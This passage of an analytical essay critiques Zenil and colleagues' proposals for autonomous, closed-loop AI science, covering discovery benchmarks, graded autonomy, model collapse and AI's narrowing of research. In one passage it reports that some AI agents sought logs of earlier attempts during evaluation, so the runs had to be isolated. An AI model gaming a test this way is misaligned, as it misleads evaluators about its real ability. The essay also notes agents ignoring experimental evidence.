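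With this method, GPT-5.5 passed 64% of the worlds within five attempts, up from 27%, and 56% on a single attempt, up from 7%, while running fewer experiments. Both five-attempt figures are multiples of one-eleventh, so Zhao and colleagues apparently used the 11 public worlds, which would mean the gain is from three worlds to seven. The result is good evidence for the paper's 2026 advice to build causal scaffolds around generative models, but poor evidence for its 2023 division of labour, since the language model still proposes and revises the hypotheses.

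Albert, a system from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), covers more sciences. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) used it to test the argument that models trained on existing text can only find variations on rules already in that text. Albert splits the work among several copies of a language model. One proposes hypotheses, another picks which to test, and a third carries out the experiment with simulated instruments. Rowstron and Chadha ran Albert in five worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules.

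In June 2026 GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the rules in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two of the chemistry rules but every rule in the causal world. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Rowstron and Chadha counted the best of three runs and did not deduct points for false rules. In early runs some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so the researchers had to isolate each run.

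In both DiscoverPhysics and Albert, the model is told that there is something to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models without telling them this in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They asked the models only to explore simulated rooms with balls and boxes. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered law. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%.

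In one room, a constant force pushed a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object temporarily switched the force off. When Astra observed the ball start moving again, it postponed its planned test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its plan. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of these counted as discoveries because it never supported its whole report with adequate experiments. Astra stopped after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500, so raising the limit did not help it.

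Yang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable, so their results may understate what the best models could do in late 2026. Still, the gap between 16.7% and 28.6% suggests that noticing a question and answering it are separate difficulties. The 2023 argument concerns only answering questions, because it starts from a problem that already needs a hypothesis.

### Proofs, findings and laws

In 2023 Zenil and colleagues wrote that language models "currently lack the depth needed for any breakthrough to happen". That may well have been true of the models of that year, but it no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems and reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions.

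A proof can require a deep new idea, so these results count against the claim that training on past work confines a model to minor variations. But a proof shows what follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, and other mathematicians or a computer can check it without an experiment. In 2023, Zenil and his coauthors identified this kind of clear test as the reason for AI's earlier successes.

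Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a comparable case in physics, in which OpenAI worked with physicists at four institutions on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. They had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation, but it turned out not to be zero when the particles move in certain directions. GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

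Here one language model supplied the hypothesis and another supplied the proof, so they did more than act as translators, the role the paper gave them. The formula still follows from the existing theory of gluons. It corrects what physicists believed about that theory without changing the theory itself.

Empirical findings are another category, because they have to agree with measurements. GPT-4's drug pairs are one example. Another comes from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, in which seven of the 14 models found a formula for how materials take up carbon dioxide that beat the best published one. GPT-5.5's formula also worked on unseen groups of data. Its margin was small, at 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie, and improving the formula for one process is a much smaller contribution than discovering a new principle.

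None of these results is a new law of nature. To discover one, a model would have to propose a principle that existing theory does not imply, and experiments would have to confirm its predictions where they differ from those of existing theory. In the simulated worlds, language models can sometimes propose such a principle when someone has hidden a law for them to find. In the real world, nobody knows in advance whether there is a law to find, and a laboratory test takes far longer than a simulation.

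## How much control people should keep, and how the paper was received

A machine that searches for scientific laws by itself may find one that no person can understand, so people have to decide how much control to keep. In 2023, Zenil and colleagues were relaxed about this. They wanted the system eventually to work "without human guidance", even on subjects that interest people less.

In 2026 Zenil and colleagues argue instead for "graded autonomy", which gives machines more independence in some fields than in others. This is a change of emphasis, because they already wrote in 2023 that people should be able to intervene in the cycle, and that researchers would have to decide case by case whether they needed to understand an experiment. But in 2023 human intervention was optional, and the machine was supposed to correct any bias that the intervention introduced. In 2026 they write that human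 intervention "must remain an integral part" of the system.

### Graded autonomy

Under graded autonomy, machines act independently where data are plentiful and risks are low, and people supervise and interpret the work elsewhere. Zenil and his coauthors expect this boundary to move as machines improve. They think materials science and molecular biology may suit near-total automation because experiments there give rapid feedback. Medicine and the social sciences would stay under human direction because their results need more interpretation.

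Rapid feedback doesn't make an experiment safe, though. A molecular biology experiment that makes a virus more infectious may also give a quick, clear result. In medicine, the obvious reason for human oversight is that a mistake can injure a patient, even if the results need no interpretation. Risk also varies too much within a field to set one level of oversight for all of it. A materials laboratory could reasonably let a machine test battery electrolytes overnight but not new explosives.

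Zenil and colleagues don't define the grades or propose a test for moving a field from one grade to another. King and Zenil's 2023 scale doesn't fill the gap, because it describes how automated a laboratory is, not how automated it should be.

Recent work in biology gives some support to near-total automation. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed-loop laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, one of King's institutions. Researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to the drug-screening robot Eve and used it to study brewer's yeast. The system could identify biological questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. This goes beyond Adam, for which people had fixed the type of question. However, the article is a university's announcement of its own success, and "minimal human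 intervention" can still involve a lot of human work.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) is more cautious. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a program can check thousands of candidates at almost no cost. Zitnik proposes that the AI review hypotheses as results arrive and record which hypothesis led to which result, while scientists choose the experiments.

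King's first robot scientist could choose its own experiments because it had a complete list of hypotheses and the price of every test. When nobody can write such a list, the program has no comparable way to calculate which experiment is worth the money, and Zitnik's division of labour makes more sense. This suggests that how much autonomy a program gets should depend on how well defined the problem is, which varies a great deal within one field.

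Graded autonomy is also hard to reconcile with a remark in the paper's conclusion that AI alone may offer "an unmatched acceleration", faster even than people and AI together. The equation behind the remark is faulty, but if the remark were true, every human checkpoint would slow research, and graded autonomy would mean accepting that delay in return for understanding and control. That position is coherent, but Zenil and his coauthors also write that "the stakes are too high to delay", and name political and social polarisation, climate change and antibiotic resistance as problems that demand about ten times as many experiments. Polarisation is a subject for social science and antibiotic resistance is partly one for medicine, so their argument for speed is strongest in the fields where they want people to stay in charge.

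### Results that work but nobody can follow

One reason to keep people involved is that AI may produce "alien" science, results that pass every test but whose reasoning no person can follow. Zenil and colleagues think researchers might come to trust such results because they are useful. They call the point at which AI-led discovery outpaces human understanding an "epistemic singularity" and expect it to arrive gradually.

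People already use some scientific results that they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it acts. Trials and experience can establish that a drug helps people like those who have taken it, but knowing the mechanism also helps predict who might be harmed and which other drugs might have the same effect. Adam probably went wrong about the yeast gene BCY1 because its model left out a relevant mechanism.

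A result can be hard to follow simply because it is long. Zenil and colleagues conceded in 2023 that models found by AID, their preferred method, might take great computational effort to scrutinise, and compared them with the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The 1976 proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could reasonably check by hand, but mathematicians understood the strategy and could write a second program to repeat the check. Zenil and colleagues worry more about explanations that use concepts people don't have. They give no scientific example of one, so they rely on chess for much of the argument.

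According to the 2026 text, the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen studied AlphaZero's games and adopted its style without working out the reasons behind it. The text cites no interview with Carlsen or analysis of his games to support this. Carlsen had been world champion since 2013, four years before DeepMind presented AlphaZero, so his success alone can't show how much the program contributed.

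A bigger problem with the analogy is that the paper describes the supposedly alien style in ordinary chess terms: pushing the pawn at the edge of the board, bringing the rooks into play early, and giving up material for a lasting positional advantage. A player who can name these ideas and judge when to use them understands quite a lot, even without being able to calculate as AlphaZero does. Carlsen is therefore a better example of someone learning from a machine than of someone trusting one blindly.

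The paper also uses freestyle chess to argue for teamwork between people and machines. It claims that mixed teams are still the strongest, but the nearest citation in the 2026 text is a 2002 article about Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. An article that old can't show who is strongest now, because chess programs have improved enormously since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and may use programs, nearly all games now end in draws, which leaves a person little room to improve on the machine. The claim may have been true when freestyle chess began, but it is a weak basis for predictions about science today. Chess also has no equivalent of choosing which problem to study, which is the main job Zenil and his coauthors want people to keep.

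Zenil and another group had discussed a related worry in a 2025 review in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to the summary in King's College London's *The age of AI Sci* (2025), accepting science led by generative AI may mean accepting "post-explanatory" science, in which prediction matters more than understanding. AlphaFold is again the example. Post-explanatory science may have no explanation at all, whereas in alien science the machine produces one that people can't grasp. A better translator between machines and people might therefore help with an alien theory, but not with a program that only predicts, because it has no theory to translate.

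The 2025 review also warns that AI could carry old errors into new work and that researchers could lose skills. Losing skills is a particular problem for graded autonomy, because people can supervise an experiment only if they still know how to judge one.

### Model collapse

The other reason for keeping control is to avoid "epistemic collapse", a term for science becoming narrow and self-referential through careless reuse of AI output. Zenil and his coauthors derive the idea from model collapse, in which a model gets worse because it learns from earlier models' output. In 2023 they attributed model collapse to "excessive training on the same data", which is closer to overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. The 2026 text correctly attributes it to models training repeatedly on their own output, but cites no study of when this happens.

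A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose a model learns the average and the spread of 100 measurements. It then generates 100 artificial measurements, a second model learns only from those, and so on. A sample of 100 tends to miss the rarest values, so each model on average sees slightly less variety than the one before. If each model estimates the variance, a measure of spread, by averaging the squared distances from the sample mean, then after $k$ generations the expected variance is

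$$E[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\sigma_0^2,$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance in the first model. With $n=100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

Now suppose that every new model trains on the original measurements plus everything that the earlier models have generated. The expected variance becomes

$$E[\sigma_k^2]=\sigma_0^2\prod_{j=2}^{k+1}\left(1-\frac{1}{nj^2}\right).$$

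The losses now shrink so quickly that, with $n=100$, the total expected loss stays below 0.7% however many generations follow. Keeping the human data therefore prevents collapse in this example. Language models are far more complicated, but the example shows that using artificial data doesn't automatically cause collapse, which depends on throwing the original data away.

Keeping old data doesn't correct its original errors or supply what it left out. New measurements can do both, so a closed loop with a real laboratory is better protected than a language model trained on its own output. The 2026 text similarly warns that an AI scientist without instruments would work in a "self-referential data loop". But new measurements only help with the questions that someone, or some program, decides to ask, so science could become narrower even if no model ever collapses.

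### Does AI narrow science?

The best evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, who also coauthored Zenil's paper. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model read titles and abstracts to identify the papers that used AI, and the team checked its choices against expert labels. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

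Another program turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. Hao and colleagues drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Engagement among scientists was also 22% lower after AI papers.

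In its abstract, the team describes the first result as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics by 4.63%. This figure compares two groups of papers, though it is easy to misread as a change over time or a count of topics that have disappeared. Adding narrow AI papers to a broad literature doesn't remove any topics from it. The literature becomes narrower only if the researchers would otherwise have worked on more varied subjects, which is plausible but harder to establish. AI was used in fewer than one paper in a hundred over the whole period, so its effect on science as a whole must also have been small so far.

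Most of these papers used older techniques, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Hao and colleagues say their results for generative AI fit the earlier pattern but are preliminary. The study therefore provides little evidence about closed loops that generate their own hypotheses.

It does identify a likely cause, the availability of data, which matters for graded autonomy. A topic's popularity and funding priority had almost nothing to do with how much researchers used AI on it. Zenil and colleagues want to give machines the most freedom in fields rich in data, which could draw even more work towards subjects that already have plenty. They also ask for governance that "preserves plurality", but don't say how it would counteract this. Surprisingly, the 2026 text doesn't cite the study, although Hao and colleagues (2024) had posted an early version more than a year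 before.

Individual scientists have good reasons to follow the trend. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, though some of that gap may reflect who chooses to use AI. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page for the study, recommends AI that looks for surprises and extends what scientists can sense and measure. A robotic laboratory could be used this way, but only if its owners reward it for unexpected results as well as confirmed ones.

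Teams using AI also had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams. If young researchers learn to judge experiments by taking part in them, smaller teams may eventually leave fewer people able to supervise the machines.

### What the paper says about risk

In 2023 Zenil and colleagues asked who should control AI systems for science, "humans or other tertiary systems we may trust". In 2026 they ask whether such systems should set their own goals, how to keep those goals aligned with human priorities, who decides which fields are safe for unsupervised exploration, and who is responsible for the discoveries. They insist these concerns are not speculative, but they mostly leave the questions open.

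Zenil and coauthors describe AI alignment as the challenge of making AI "relevant to human goals and values". This is weaker than the usual meaning, that a system pursues the goals people intend. A machine could do relevant medical research and still cut corners that its operators would never have accepted. The paper suggests that measures based on the theory of computation could serve as a proxy for alignment, and points to SuperARC, a test by Zenil and others of how well a system compresses and predicts data. Such a test may measure ability, but a very able system can have bad goals.

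Neither text mentions human extinction, so the paper isn't evidence that its authors expect AI to cause it, or that they rule it out. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) warns that scientists "may no longer be in control", but in context this refers to control over the scientific process.

### Reception

That announcement, dated 2 April 2026, makes the paper sound more radical than it is. Zenil predicts systems that "will actively do science without a scientist in the loop" and compares the possible result to discovering extraterrestrial intelligence. He also says we may have to choose between keeping science within human comprehension and letting machines do science we can't fully understand. Graded autonomy is meant to avoid a single choice for all of science by allowing different answers in different fields. Later in the announcement,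 King's College London reports that the researchers consider collaboration between people and machines the most realistic and desirable outcome.

*Generative closed-loop AI*, a short comment from materials scientists at the University of Oxford, calls the possible break with human reasoning "a fascinating concept". It suggests that scientists may move into research governance, deciding when to trust a machine and when to challenge it, and that peer review has given them some practice. But a peer reviewer can ask an author to explain a step, whereas a machine that produced an alien theory might have no explanation the reviewer could follow. The paper's coauthor Andrew Briggs belongs to the same Oxford department, so the comment isn't an outside view, and neither is the announcement from King's.

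Published criticism that names the paper is scarce. Outsiders have mostly argued about autonomous science in general, though some of their objections apply to this paper. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, doubts that science needs more speed, and quotes a comparison of speeding it up to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. This challenges the belief of Zenil and his coauthors that science needs ten to a hundred times more experiments. If the obstacle is the way institutions fund and reward research, more experiments could make the delays worse. Zenil and his coauthors recognise that validation can become a bottleneck, but they mostly propose more automation as the solution.

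Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, objects to treating science as a sequence of steps. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Walker argues that scientists usually work out their methods after making discoveries, and invoke "the scientific method" mainly when writing for peer review. If so, a machine could carry out all five stages of the loop and still miss part of what produces new knowledge. Zenil and his coauthors partly answer this with a larger cycle that includes the curiosity and history of a scientific community, but they know least about how to automate that part.

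The most detailed objection comes from Bisht and colleagues, in a position paper called *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. According to the newsletter Decoding Science, they support AI as a collaborator but think today's systems have structural faults that scale won't fix. Published papers leave out most failures and much practical knowledge, so a model that learns from them doesn't learn when to give up. Training on human ratings pushes models towards answers that most raters like. When the team asked six models from Anthropic and OpenAI for new hypotheses based on a paper, the answers were similar, even across the two companies. We would need to know how much human scientists differ on the same task to judge how serious this is, but the similarity suggests that consulting several models is a poor substitute for consulting several people.

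Bisht and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues, who ran AI agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored experimental evidence 68% of the time. This is a serious fault in a system meant to learn from each experiment.

The 2026 text does not directly address these points, but its proposals answer some of them. A robotic laboratory can record every failed experiment, which would gradually supply the missing evidence about failure. A separate program can also force a language model to respond to results, as EvoSCM did in simulated worlds by rejecting revisions that contradicted earlier experiments. The neglect of evidence therefore looks more like a fault in the surrounding system than a permanent limit of language models.

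The proposals answer the objection about choosing problems less well. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of numerical data, while many of the hardest questions have very little. Decoding Science cites the *Nature* study in support. Evans helped to write that study, which is some of the best evidence against letting machines choose problems.
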